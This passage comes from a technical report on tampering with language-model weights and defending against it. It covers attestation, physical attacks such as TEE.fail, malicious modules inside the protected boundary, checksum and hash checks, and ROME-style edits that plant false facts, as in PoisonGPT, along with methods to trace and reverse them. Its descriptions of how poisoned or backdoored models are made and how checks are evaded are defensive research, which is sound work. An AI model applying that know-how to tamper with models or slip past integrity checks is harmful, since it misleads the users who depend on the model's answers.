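NVIDIA says the aim is to remove the need to trust the host, so that a company can run someone else's private model on its own servers without exposing the weights to its administrators, hypervisor or host operating system. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the platform operator manages the physical machine, firmware updates, network and storage, but must not have access to unencrypted weights, the keys that decrypt them, or the decrypted contents of memory.

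Of the components in the table above, the host's operating system, the hypervisor, the BMC and the DPU are therefore outside the boundary, while the virtual machine's own operating system, the GPU driver, the serving program, the processor, the graphics card and the firmware that enforces the protection are inside it. The hardware should block a DPU from writing to the protected weights. Eclypsium used this kind of path, but neither 何 nor Kalaycı reports a test with confidential computing turned on.

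Encryption also limits what an attacker can do if a write gets through. Memory encryption commonly works on blocks of 16 bytes, enough for eight 16-bit weights. Someone who overwrites an encrypted block without knowing the key cannot choose the decrypted values, and all eight weights are scrambled. Such a change could ruin the model, but it would be a very poor way to alter one medical answer.

### Attestation, step by step

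A customer who rents a server in another company's building cannot see whether any of this protection is on. Attestation provides evidence. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* names three requirements: the manufacturer vouches for each device before shipping it, the device produces signed claims about itself, and a verifier checks those claims against a policy. For a language model on a protected server, the process usually goes like this:

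1. The manufacturer gives each processor and graphics card a private key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the protected virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software that goes into it. The result is called a measurement.
3. The verifier, who may be acting for the owner of the weights, sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains both the measurement and this number, so an attacker cannot pass off an old report as a new one.
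4. The graphics card signs a report on its own firmware and settings.
5. The verifier checks the signatures and certificates, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
6. If everything matches, a key service releases the key for the weights. Software inside the boundary decrypts them and loads them onto the card.

A measurement often has to cover several pieces of software that start one after another. The hardware can combine them in a single value M, which it updates for each new piece:

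M_new = H(M_old ‖ H(piece))

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins the two values end to end. Suppose the pieces are the virtual machine's firmware, its operating system and the serving program, in that order. Changing one bit of the operating system changes its hash, and therefore the value of M at that step and every later step. A malicious program that starts later can add its own hash to M, but it has no practical way to restore M to the approved value. The verifier needs to store only the final value to recognize a genuine system.

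The processor's report and the graphics card's report have to be linked. Fortanix's *Composite attestation* explains that the standard reports from Intel and AMD processors cover only the processor's side, whereas a language model runs mostly on the graphics card. Someone could turn on the processor's protection, pass that check and still send the weights to an unprotected card. Composite attestation closes this loophole. According to Fortanix, the processor's measurement includes a cryptographic reference to the state of the card, which links the two reports. Fortanix has an interest in pointing out the loophole because it sells this kind of verification, but the loophole is real.

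### Whether the measurement covers the weights

A server's measurements usually don't cover the model's weights directly, because the serving program loads them from a separate file after startup. Two servers could therefore produce matching measurements while one ran a genuine model and the other ran a copy of PoisonGPT.

An operator can close this gap at loading time in several ways. The simplest is to put the expected hash of the weights in the software that the processor measures, and have that software reject any file that does not match. A verifier who approves the software then also knows which weights it accepts. The loading program can instead hash the weights and add the result to M, which makes the hash part of the signed report. The owner can also encrypt the weights with a method that detects alterations, so a tampered file will not decrypt.

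All of these methods establish that the weights were correct when they entered the boundary. To conclude that the weights are still correct an hour later, we must also assume that nothing outside the boundary can write to them and that nothing inside has changed them. Confidential computing ensures the first condition, but the second depends on the software. If a program inside the boundary changes a weight, a new report will differ from the old one only in its random number and signature, unless an approved program hashes the weights again.

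Some newer designs try to collect evidence after startup. The security company Invary describes a three-layer framework for continuous attestation. The first layer covers hardware and firmware, and the second covers the operating system, programs and other software. The third involves monitoring for signs of intrusion while the system runs, such as changes to the core of the operating system or unusual network traffic. Weights in memory would belong in the third layer, and checking them requires a fresh measurement of the weights themselves, not just a report that the operating system is healthy.

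### Physical attacks

Confidential computing is much weaker against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers released TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes it as cheap and simple. The attacker places a small piece of hardware between a memory module and its motherboard slot, and must also control the core of the host's operating system. The attack takes about three minutes.

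The second condition, complete control of the host's operating system, is less of an obstacle than it seems, because all three manufacturers promise that their protection holds even against an attacker who has that control. The protection fails against the added hardware. Manufacturers generally exclude physical attacks from their security promises, but a customer who reads that the cloud provider "cannot" see or change the weights might not realize this.

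If an attacker extracted a key that signs attestation reports, another computer with no protection could use it to produce reports that looked genuine. A practical way to forge the signatures would have the same effect, so any attestation system that uses an elliptic curve affected by the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 would need new keys or a new signature method.

Physical access to the servers therefore matters a great deal. Confidential computing is a strong defense against remote attackers like Eclypsium's, but a cloud provider's own technician could potentially use a physical attack like TEE.fail. A hospital that trusts its provider but worries about network intruders can tolerate this gap. A government that does not trust the provider would also need to control the building or rule out physical tampering some other way.

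### Changes made inside the boundary

A program inside the protected area can read and write the weights because it needs to use them. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, describe a laboratory test in which a malicious Python module used this access to rewrite a model's weights in GPU memory and corrupt its answers. The module used ROME, the method behind PoisonGPT. Python modules are ready-made pieces of code, and a serving program may depend on hundreds of them from many authors. Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells software to detect this kind of tampering.

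Confidential computing would not have stopped that module if the module had been inside the protected virtual machine. The hardware separates the virtual machine from everything outside it, but does not distinguish programs inside that should change weights from those that should not. Attestation might help if the module was part of the software that the processor measured at startup. If the verifier's list of expected measurements came from a clean version, the measurements would differ and the key service would withhold the key. If the operator had approved the software without noticing the module, the measurements would match. If the module arrived after startup, the launch measurement would not include it.

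Flaws in approved software cause a similar problem. An attacker who exploits a bug in the serving program while it runs can gain that program's access to the weights, and the startup measurement will still be correct. Attestation can show which version of the software is running, but a verifier can use this to reject versions with known flaws only if someone keeps the list of approved versions up to date. NVIDIA assigns the provider of the confidential-computing software responsibility for patching it and for measurements that others can verify.

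An operator can reduce these risks by keeping the software inside the boundary small, allowing no new code after startup, and letting as few programs as possible write to the weights. These restrictions are inconvenient because operators often want to add monitoring tools, update libraries or swap adapters without restarting a large model. Each exception adds another program that could change the model's answers.

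## Detecting a small change from the weights or the answers

An operator can verify a model's signature before loading it and use attestation to confirm which software started, but neither step shows that the weights in memory are still correct later. If the operator kept a fingerprint of the correct weights, it can compute a new one and compare the two. Someone who downloads an altered model may have no correct copy, and would then have to look for traces of an edit in the weights themselves. A customer who uses a model over the internet cannot see the weights and has to judge the model by its answers.

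### Checksums for groups of weights

A checksum is a short value computed from a longer list of numbers. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, use checksums to protect image classifiers with 8-bit weights. RADAR divides each layer into groups, adds up the weights in each group and reduces the sum M to a signature of two bits:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2, S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. The correct signatures stay in a small memory on the processor chip, which Rowhammer is assumed not to reach. Whenever the processor fetches a group from main memory, it recomputes the signature and compares it with the stored one.

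Suppose a group contains the integers 12, −7, 5 and 3:

| Change | Weights | Sum | Signature (S_A, S_B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, −7, 5, 3 | 13 | 0, 0 |
| Top bit of the first weight flips | −116, −7, 5, 3 | −115 | 1, 1 |
| Top bits of the first two weights flip | −116, 121, 5, 3 | 13 | 0, 0 |

The check catches the single flip but misses the pair, because the first flip subtracts 128 and the second adds it back.

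RADAR counters this in two ways. First, it uses a secret key to choose which weights change sign before it adds them. If the key reverses the second weight, the correct sum is 12 + 7 + 5 + 3 = 27, and the two flips change it to −229, which has a different signature. But a random key reverses exactly one of the two weights only half the time. RADAR therefore also builds each group from weights that are far apart in the layer, at a secret spacing, so that the attacker doesn't know which weights share a group.

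In 100 simulated attacks on ResNet-18 with ten bit flips each, RADAR caught an average of 9.6 flips per attack when it checked weights in groups of 512. One caught flip is enough to raise an alarm, so RADAR is much less likely to miss a whole attack than a single flip. In a small test layer of 512 weights, divided into groups of 32, ten random top-bit flips escaped detection about once in 100,000 trials.

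The signatures for ResNet-18 take up 5.6 kilobytes. The check added 1.83 percent to the running time on a simulated processor. The figure of less than 1 percent in the paper's abstract excludes the time needed to mix the groups.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the checksums but not the secrets. One adds ten flips in the opposite direction to cancel the first ten. This greatly reduced detection when neighboring weights shared a group but had little effect when the groups were mixed. Another avoids the top bit, where RADAR is strongest, and flips the second bit instead. Each flip then changes the sum by only 64, which alters S_B about half the time. This attacker needs about 30 flips instead of ten to do similar damage to ResNet-20, and a third signature bit detects those flips too. All these tests used attacks that ruin a classifier. An attacker who wants one wrong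 answer may need fewer flips, which would give the check fewer chances to detect the attack.

### Why RADAR's repair fails on language models

When RADAR finds a corrupted group of weights, it sets them all to zero. Most weights are close to zero anyway, so this does less harm than leaving one huge wrong value in place. After ten bit flips had cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8 to 0.18 percent, the repair raised it to 60.7 percent with groups of 512 weights and 66.3 percent with groups of 128. The abstract's figure of "above 69%" does not match these results.

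*Rotated Robustness* applied RADAR to language models in 2026, with much worse results. In all eight models, perplexity rose above 100 within 100 chosen flips. When software flipped three in every 10,000 bits at random, unprotected versions of four models failed in 0.1 to 3.4 percent of trials, while versions with RADAR failed in every trial. At that rate, a group of 512 weights contains 1.2 flips on average, so RADAR erased a large share of each model in response to flips that would usually have been harmless.

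This failure comes from the repair, not the detection. An operator who used the same alarm to stop the model and reload it from a verified file would avoid the problem but would interrupt service.

### From short hashes to a full keyed hash

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, replace the sum with a hash of eight bits for a whole layer. It processes the weights one at a time:

h_n = T[h_(n−1) XOR x_n]

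Here x_n is the next weight, XOR marks the bits in which two numbers differ, and T is a shuffled list of the numbers from 0 to 255. No two inputs to T give the same output, so if one weight changes, the hash differs from that point to the end. HashTAG therefore catches every change to a single weight. If several weights in a layer change, a later change can cancel an earlier one, with a probability of 1 in 256. This is the chance of a miss, although the paper calls it a lower bound on detection.

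To save time, HashTAG hashes only the layers that an attack is most likely to target. It ranks them by multiplying each weight by its gradient and squaring the result. In tests of 50 attacks on each of six classifiers, hashing one to five layers caught every attack without a false alarm. The check took at most 1.8 milliseconds, less than 1 percent of the time the classifier needed on a small graphics processor.

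HashTAG's obvious weakness is that it leaves the other layers unchecked. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume an attacker who knows which layers it covers, but their experiments use the ordinary Bit-Flip Attack, which doesn't try to avoid those layers. The perfect score shows that they predicted the ordinary attack's targets well, but it is little evidence of how HashTAG would perform against an attacker who deliberately avoids the checked layers.

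A full keyed hash closes these gaps. The operator combines a secret key with all the weights and computes a cryptographic hash, such as a 256-bit value based on SHA-256. Changing any weight produces a different value, except with a probability of about 1 in 2^256. The hash detects a single flipped bit as reliably as a rank-one edit to 45 million weights, whatever the pattern of the change. Without the key, an attacker who can overwrite the stored value still cannot compute a new one that matches the altered weights.

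| Check | What it covers | Chance of missing a change |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | All groups, mainly the top bits | Depends on the bits; about half for two top-bit flips in one group with a random key |
| HashTAG | Chosen layers | None for one weight; 1 in 256 for several weights in one layer |
| Full keyed hash | Every bit | About 1 in 2^256 |

The usual objection to general-purpose checks is their overhead. Li and colleagues reject them as too slow, though the check they measured was a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a common error-detecting code that has no key. On ResNet-18, it added 9.7 percent to the running time. It also needed 36.4 kilobytes of storage, because it kept a separate code for every group of 512 weights. One hash for the entire model takes only 32 bytes, but it cannot show where the damage is.

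For a large model, the delay matters more than the storage. A language model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. A processor core that hashes 2 gigabytes per second would need eight seconds to check it all, which is too slow to do before every token but easy to do every few minutes. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer between checks, and the next check would miss any change the attacker had already reversed. RADAR avoids this gap by checking weights as the processor uses them.

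All these checks also depend on the program that runs them. RADAR assumes that the attacker cannot alter the operating system's kernel. An attacker with root access could alter the checking program, so the program and its key need to be in a protected environment.

### Making the flips less harmful

Some defenses try to keep the model working despite tampering, rather than detect it. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds extra exits to an image classifier, each a small classifier attached to a hidden layer. For each image, the system randomly chooses a few exits and accepts the answer of the first one whose confidence is high enough. Many images leave the network before the last layer, so an attack on that layer doesn't affect them. *Aegis* also trains the exits on a copy of the network with simulated bit flips.

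They tested Aegis on two kinds of classifier and four sets of images, with 50 flips per attack. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defense except for the random choices:

| Attack | Success without a defense | With Aegis | With Aegis, attacker knows the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Bit Trojan | 64–100% | 10–36% | 27–58% |
| Wrong label for one image | 52–100% | 0.3–20% | 10–61% |
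| ProFlip, a backdoor that can use any layer | 77–99% | 16–34% | 26–44% |

According to the paper's abstract, Aegis reduces the attack success rate by a factor of five to ten. Against an informed attacker, the reduction was often closer to a factor of two. The smallest was a factor of about 1.2, when the success rate of the Targeted Bit Trojan fell from 71 to 58 percent. Aegis lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and early exits roughly halved the running time on small devices.

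*An Empirical Study of Aegis* (Saragih, Goel and colleagues, 2024), a student project, found that images no longer spread evenly across the exits on the simple digits of MNIST, because most left early. This weakens the defense, because an attacker can target the most-used exits. In all four comparisons, training the exits on rotated, blurred and partly erased images stopped ProFlip slightly better than training them on simulated flips. The students did not test an attacker who knew the defense.

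Changing the number format can make a network harder to ruin but easier to implant with a trojan. A binarized network stores most of its weights as −1 or +1, so no flip can make a weight enormous. Wang and colleagues cite a result that ruining such a network takes 40 to 300 times as many flips. But in their own test, the Targeted Bit Trojan needed only 50 flips in a binarized network, compared with 206 in the ordinary version. Binarization also lowered accuracy by 1 to 11 percentage points.

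This is a reason for caution about the most promising defense for language models. *Rotated Robustness* traced the worst single-bit failures in OPT-125M to one entry of the vector entering a feed-forward block. That entry reached about 6, while its neighbors stayed mostly between −0.2 and 0.2, so it magnified any error in the weights it multiplied. The defense spreads large entries over many positions. If X is the input and W the weight matrix, it uses

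XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

where Q is a matrix for which QQᵀ leaves everything unchanged. The layer's output is the same apart from rounding, but an entry of 6 spread evenly over 64 positions contributes only 6/√64 = 0.75 to each.

The researchers gave the attacker the transformed weights and their gradients, and ran a new search for each defense. Unprotected models passed a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips. With the defense, OPT-125M lasted for 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B for 99, while the other six models stayed below that perplexity for all 100 flips. They report that an attacker who knew every detail needed thousands of bit changes to recreate a particular one-bit failure. The defense increased the time to process a prompt by 5 to 14 percent and the time to generate each new token by up to 10 percent.

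QuaRot, a similar rotation designed for compressing models, did about as well on the five largest models, so some operators may already have much of this protection. But the tests measure general damage, not whether the rotation makes it harder to plant a false answer. Binarization shows that a model can resist one without resisting the other.

### Finding an edit without a clean copy

Someone who has only the altered model can't use a hash to detect the change. Youssef and colleagues point out that an edit like ROME's adds no weights and no delay, so the model's size and speed don't reveal it either. Earlier methods examined the model's internal state for signs of editing but needed a list of suspect facts.

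EditScope, the tracing method in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tries to recover the planted answer from the weights alone. The researchers made 600 edited versions of a matrix and trained another part of the model to produce the planted answer whenever one of them was in place. The prompt was always the same meaningless sequence of tokens, so only the edited matrix carried information about the answer. They then tested the method on edits that were not used in training.

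To reverse an edit, the researchers split the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one parts, ordered from largest to smallest:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

A ROME edit is a rank-one matrix, often strong enough to be among the largest components of the edited weight matrix. In GPT-2 XL, the first component points in almost the same direction as the edit, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. Removing the first few components therefore removes most of the edit, along with some of the original matrix. In Llama 3, the first component has a similarity of only 0.20, and the edit is spread over several components.

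The table shows how often EditScope identified the planted answer across the edits, and how often the reversal restored the original model's next token. All the methods except ROME change several matrices at once.

| Model | Editing method | Planted answer named | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 96.5% | 80.0% |
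| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 91.2% | 62.9% |
| GPT-2 XL and GPT-J | MEND | over 99% | over 70% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 91.2% | 54.9% |
| Mistral 7B | MEMIT | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 1.9% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 2.8% | 64% |

For kinds of facts missing from the training examples, accuracy with ROME fell by no more than about five points. The method would therefore probably have recovered "Yuri Gagarin" from PoisonGPT, which was made by editing GPT-J with ROME.

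Detecting the edit would not have shown that it concerned the Moon landing. A separate classifier predicts the type of fact that was edited, such as a person's profession or a company's headquarters. Among 30 types, it chose the right one 65 percent of the time for GPT-2 XL and 27 percent for Llama 3, compared with about 3 percent for random guessing.

AlphaEdit is the closest example here to an attack designed to evade the method, although its developers had a different aim. It keeps an edit away from directions used for the model's other knowledge, which also makes the planted answer less prominent in the weights. Tracing then fails almost completely. Reversal still works, but in Llama 3 the best result required removing 2,162 parts, more than half of the matrix. With ROME, removing 15 parts was enough, and the repaired Llama 3 did as well as the edited one on six language tests.

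The reversal rates are also the best results from trying many settings. A defender who does not know the original answers cannot tell which setting is best, though for ROME the choice matters little after the first dozen parts.

A larger practical problem with tracing is that the researchers made its 600 training examples by editing the clean model, which the defender supposedly does not have. A defender who has the clean model can find the edit by subtracting one matrix from the other. Reversal needs no training, so it better suits a defender without the clean model.

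Both methods also assume that someone has edited the model. To test that assumption, the researchers removed between zero and 15 parts from a matrix and counted how many different continuations the model gave for the same text. GPT-J gave an average of 2.5 with an edited matrix and 1.4 with the original, while Llama 3 gave 1.8 and 1.4. The gap is small, especially in Llama 3. The researchers don't report the rate of false alarms, which an operator would need before rejecting a model on this evidence.

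### Test questions and exact outputs

A test set of ordinary questions finds widespread damage quickly and narrow damage very slowly. If tampering affects one prompt in 100,000, the chance that 10,000 random questions include at least one affected prompt is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5 percent

A 95 percent chance of detecting the change requires about 300,000 questions and a reliable way to recognize the wrong answer. Random questions are practically useless for finding a backdoor triggered by a nonsense word.

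Better-chosen questions make a small change easier to detect. For example, the operator of a medical system can ask it about every drug it covers, in several wordings, which may take only a few thousand questions. But this finds only errors in facts the questions cover.

Testers can also choose inputs by how sensitive the model's output is to the weights, rather than by subject. A small change Δw in the weights changes an output y by roughly the gradient ∂y/∂w multiplied by Δw. They can look for inputs with large gradients for as many weights as possible, so that almost any change shows up in the output. Li and colleagues cite *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) as a method for detecting small weight changes.

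Comparing a model's scores for possible answers can also reveal changes that don't alter its written answers. Before TFL's attack, "George" led "John" by 9 points in Llama's scores. A change that closed half that gap would have been obvious in the scores but left the written answer the same.

Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, use exact numbers in this way. Their system runs one fixed test input through a language model and compares the result of the last layer with a stored reference. Any difference counts as an alarm. They flipped 500,000 random bits, one at a time, in each of ten models with between 1 and about 30 billion weights:

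| Length of the test input | Single flips caught | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8–48% | 0.3–0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1–99.8% | 1.0–7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8–99.9% | 3.5–28.9% |

Longer inputs reveal more flips because a changed weight affects the output only when the number it multiplies is large enough that rounding doesn't erase the difference, and this is more likely to happen at least once with more tokens. The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits and did not noticeably change perplexity.

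The test runs after each prompt and before the user sees the answer. It can detect problems that a hash of the weights would miss, such as a damaged instruction in the mathematics library, as long as the test input uses the damaged part. It would not detect a flip in another user's stored cache. The comparison requires the hardware to repeat a calculation exactly. Floating-point sums can change slightly when a program adds the same numbers in a different order, so a software update or a different graphics card could cause a false alarm.

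When LM-Fix finds a fault, it can repair up to 50 weights per layer from redundant data that takes up 1.9 to 5 percent of the model's memory. The researchers report that this is more than 100 times faster than reloading the model. *BitFlipScope* (2025) also aims to locate and repair flips in language models.

LM-Fix caught every tested version of two published attacks that weaken a model's refusals with 5 to 25 bit flips. Neither attack tries to avoid detection, and some of the researchers behind LM-Fix also developed one of them. Tahmasivand and colleagues assume an attacker who knows all the model's weights, but they did not test one who also knows the test input and tries to leave its result unchanged. Keeping the input secret and replacing it regularly would make such an attack harder, though each new input needs a reference result from a copy of the model known to be clean.

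### Comparing answers with a reference model

A customer of an online service usually sees only text. If the service claims to run an open model, the customer can check its answers against a trusted copy of that model. The copy processes the prompt together with the service's answer and calculates how probable each token was. This takes one pass, whereas generating a new answer would take one pass per token.

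In TFL's example, an untouched Llama model gives "George" about 8,000 times the probability of "John", so an answer that begins with "John" would be suspicious. It would not prove tampering, because many services choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, and over thousands of answers some very unlikely tokens appear by chance. The customer can check by asking the question again, since a tampered model should repeat the mistake nearly every time and an untouched one almost never.

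If one answer in 100,000 is affected, checking 100,000 random answers from real traffic has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, the same as with random test questions. Real traffic has the advantage of containing the prompts that the attacker cares about, including any triggers. Checking all of it would expose a planted answer the first time a user received one, but would require paying to run a second model on every answer.

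A smaller second model would need less computation. Javaheripi and Koushanfar describe such a checker for image classifiers. If the two networks disagree, the system repeats the calculation and accepts the main network's new answer. This corrects a momentary error, but altered weights produce the same wrong answer again. A small model also stores fewer facts, so when it checks factual answers, many disagreements would come from its own mistakes.

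The reference model also has to be free of tampering. Two copies of PoisonGPT would give the same false answer about the Moon landing, so comparing them would not reveal the change. For a closed model, only the provider has the weights, so customers would depend on the provider or an auditor with access to make the comparison.

Without a reference, a customer can compare a model's answers with one another. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest this for future work, including a check that answers stay the same when the wording changes. Such checks could expose ROME's edits, which often fail when a question uses a synonym or asks about the fact in reverse. For example, an edited model might name Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but describe Armstrong as the first to walk there. Unaltered models sometimes give contradictory answers too, so an inconsistency is a reason to investigate a fact,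 not evidence of tampering.

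## Whether localized knowledge makes small tampering easier

Several of the attacks described so far change a tiny part of a model and get a specific wrong answer. One tempting explanation is that a model keeps each fact in its own small place, so an attacker only has to find that place and overwrite it. This argument rests on five claims:

1. Changing a small part of a model can change a single fact.
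2. An attacker can find that part in advance.
3. The change leaves the model's other answers intact.
4. The attacker's route into the system can make the change.
5. A small change escapes checks.

Each claim holds only under certain conditions, and evidence for one is often evidence against another. For example, a single bit flip is the smallest possible change, but the single flips with the largest effects ruined the whole model.

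### One weight for one fact

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an idealized example of perfect localization. In a feed-forward block, the first matrix produces a list of numbers, each the output of a unit called a neuron. Suppose one neuron is active only when the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, one entry in the block's output means "in San Francisco", and a single weight connects the two. If that weight is large, the model recalls where the bridge is. Setting it to zero would remove only that fact.

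Concepts rarely line up with single neurons, so a fact can be local and simple in form without being sparse. Suppose the bridge corresponds to a pattern across 100 neurons, and its location to a pattern across 1,000 entries of the output. The connection then runs through 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 weights, each of which carries a small share of this fact and of many others. The connection is rank one, so 1,100 numbers can describe it, but rewriting it means changing 100,000 weights.

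### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) tried to trace facts to individual neurons in BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. For a fact such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, they raised each neuron's output step by step from zero to its normal value and added up the effect on the probability of "Dublin". They kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings, which left about four per fact. Setting the outputs of those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29 percent, and doubling the outputs raised it by 31 percent. When they chose neurons just for being very active, setting the outputs to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5 percent.

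Dai and colleagues partly chose the figure of four, because they adjusted their cutoff until each kind of fact had an average of two to five neurons. Each neuron in BERT has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, so four neurons have more than 6,000 weights. A 29 percent fall in the correct answer's probability also often leaves it the most probable word. For example, if "Dublin" starts at 90 percent, it falls to about 64 percent.

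Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these", so the method locates grammar as readily as facts. Suppressing the two neurons lowered BERT's accuracy at matching these words to nouns by at most 5.2 percentage points. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less probable, a word that often precedes plural nouns but does not require them. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer 2 to 48 percent of the time. They conclude that the neurons hold patterns of word co-occurrence, which they do not consider knowledge.

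They make the same objection to ROME. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. These failures are a strong objection to the idea that ROME rewrites a fact, but a weaker one to the attack, since an attacker may only want a false answer to the most common wording.

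*Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the method of Dai and colleagues to 20 prompts in one layer of another model and found largely the same neurons each time, whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter". Turning off the 20 highest-scoring neurons raised the probability of the right answer by eight percentage points, when it should have fallen if those neurons stored the answer. Twenty prompts are too few to overturn the results from BERT, but they show that a neuron with a large influence on an answer does not necessarily store it.

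The best recent evidence for localization concerns people and places rather than single facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B for neurons that respond consistently to one name. For 131 of 200 well-known names, it found a neuron whose suppression sharply reduced recall about that name without breaking the model. When the output of the Barack Obama neuron was reversed and tripled, the model's recall score for Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The same neuron responded to most misspellings of Obama's name.

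They also replaced names in questions with "X" and switched on the matching neurons. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, a right answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when they switched on another name's neuron. They chose the best activation strength for each name, which may have inflated the result, and the effects were weaker in the other six models they tested. They changed the neurons' outputs while the model ran, not its weights. A neuron that affects everything the model recalls about Obama is also a poor target for someone who wants to change only his birthplace.

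### Where a fact seems to be and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues chose the layer for ROME using causal tracing. They first added random noise to the vectors for a subject's name to make the right answer less likely. In one example, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" as the Space Needle's location from 92.3 to 0.1 percent. They then restored the original values at one point inside the model. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the more information about the fact they expected to find at that point.

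In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps an editor change it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly, traced where each one seemed to be stored, and edited it with ROME at nine different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, edits worked slightly less well for facts that seemed to be stored there.

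ROME also worked well at every tested layer except the last, achieving on average more than 96 percent of the largest possible increase in the false answer's probability. Much of the variation between layers therefore probably comes from the last one. Hase and colleagues then tried other versions of the task and found one in which tracing did predict editing success. In that version, the goal is to restore the true answer from the noisy prompt, which closely resembles the tracing procedure. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

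This result counts against the theory that facts are stored in findable places, but it does not help the defender. An attacker who can overwrite an answer at almost any layer does not need to know where the original is stored. *TFL* also succeeded without that information, because its search measures which flips produce the false answer.

Later work partly supports this. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts share the same best layer for editing, whatever their subject. In *HiEdit* (2026), which makes many edits in a row to Llama 3 8B, choosing layers separately for each fact worked better than choosing them at random. The two findings are compatible because random choice is a much weaker baseline than the best fixed layer.

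*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) offers an explanation. The researchers studied 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they let a few layers process Merkel's name and fed the other layers values from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the other layers did not need to process Merkel's name.

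Recalling most facts required several layers. The shortest routes the researchers found averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the original token vectors as a step, and often skipped layers in between. For about 80 percent of the facts, they also found a second, longer route that gave the same answer. They suggest that an edit works by interfering at a stage the calculation has to pass through, which need not be where the fact is stored.

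On this view, an attacker might have to block several routes to erase a fact, but would only have to add a strong enough false signal to the route in use to replace it. Hochman and colleagues tested neither attack, and they do not know whether models use the second route in normal operation.

### Weights that break the whole model

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to write text and raise its perplexity about a thousandfold. According to Apple's *The Super Weight*, a summary of the research, Llama-7B has one such weight. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than this one, did little harm.

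The super weight creates one very large value early in the model, which later layers pass along. This value lowers the probability of common words such as "the". Without it, those words become more likely and meaningful words less likely. Unlike a weight that carries one fact, the super weight affects every answer.

Larger models have similar weak points. Qin and colleagues (2026), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, report that turning off between three and ten neurons is enough to destroy a model's use of language. In one example, with three neurons turned off, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave garbled characters when asked for the capital of France and also failed a question about the language of Brazil. Someone who asked only the first question might conclude that those neurons stored the word "Paris", so a claim to have found where a model stores a fact needs unrelated questions as a control.

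Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal test on ten models. In five, they removed the weights at the positions that Yu and colleagues had published, and all five models collapsed. In the other five, they removed the largest weights and saw no measurable effect. The result shows that size alone does not identify a super weight. They conclude that not all models have the weakness, but they chose the weights differently in the two groups, so a better search might have found a super weight in the other five models.

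They also tried to teach two OLMo models to answer science questions by training only their largest weights. Accuracy fell to about 25 percent, no better than guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 random positions in the same kind of matrix raised OLMo-1B's accuracy from about 61 to 64 percent, and a low-rank change to a whole set of matrices raised it to 67 percent. The paper calls all these large weights "super weights", although Yu and colleagues list only two in OLMo-1B and four in OLMo-7B. Still, the experiment suggests that training the weights a model is most easily broken through is a poor way to teach it something new.

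### Facts that share weights

Similar facts appear to share some weights. In BERT, two facts of the same kind, such as two countries' capitals, had an average of 1.2 knowledge neurons in common out of about four, while facts of different kinds shared almost none. An edit is therefore most likely to disturb the facts most similar to its target, which fits ROME's tendency to change answers about related subjects.

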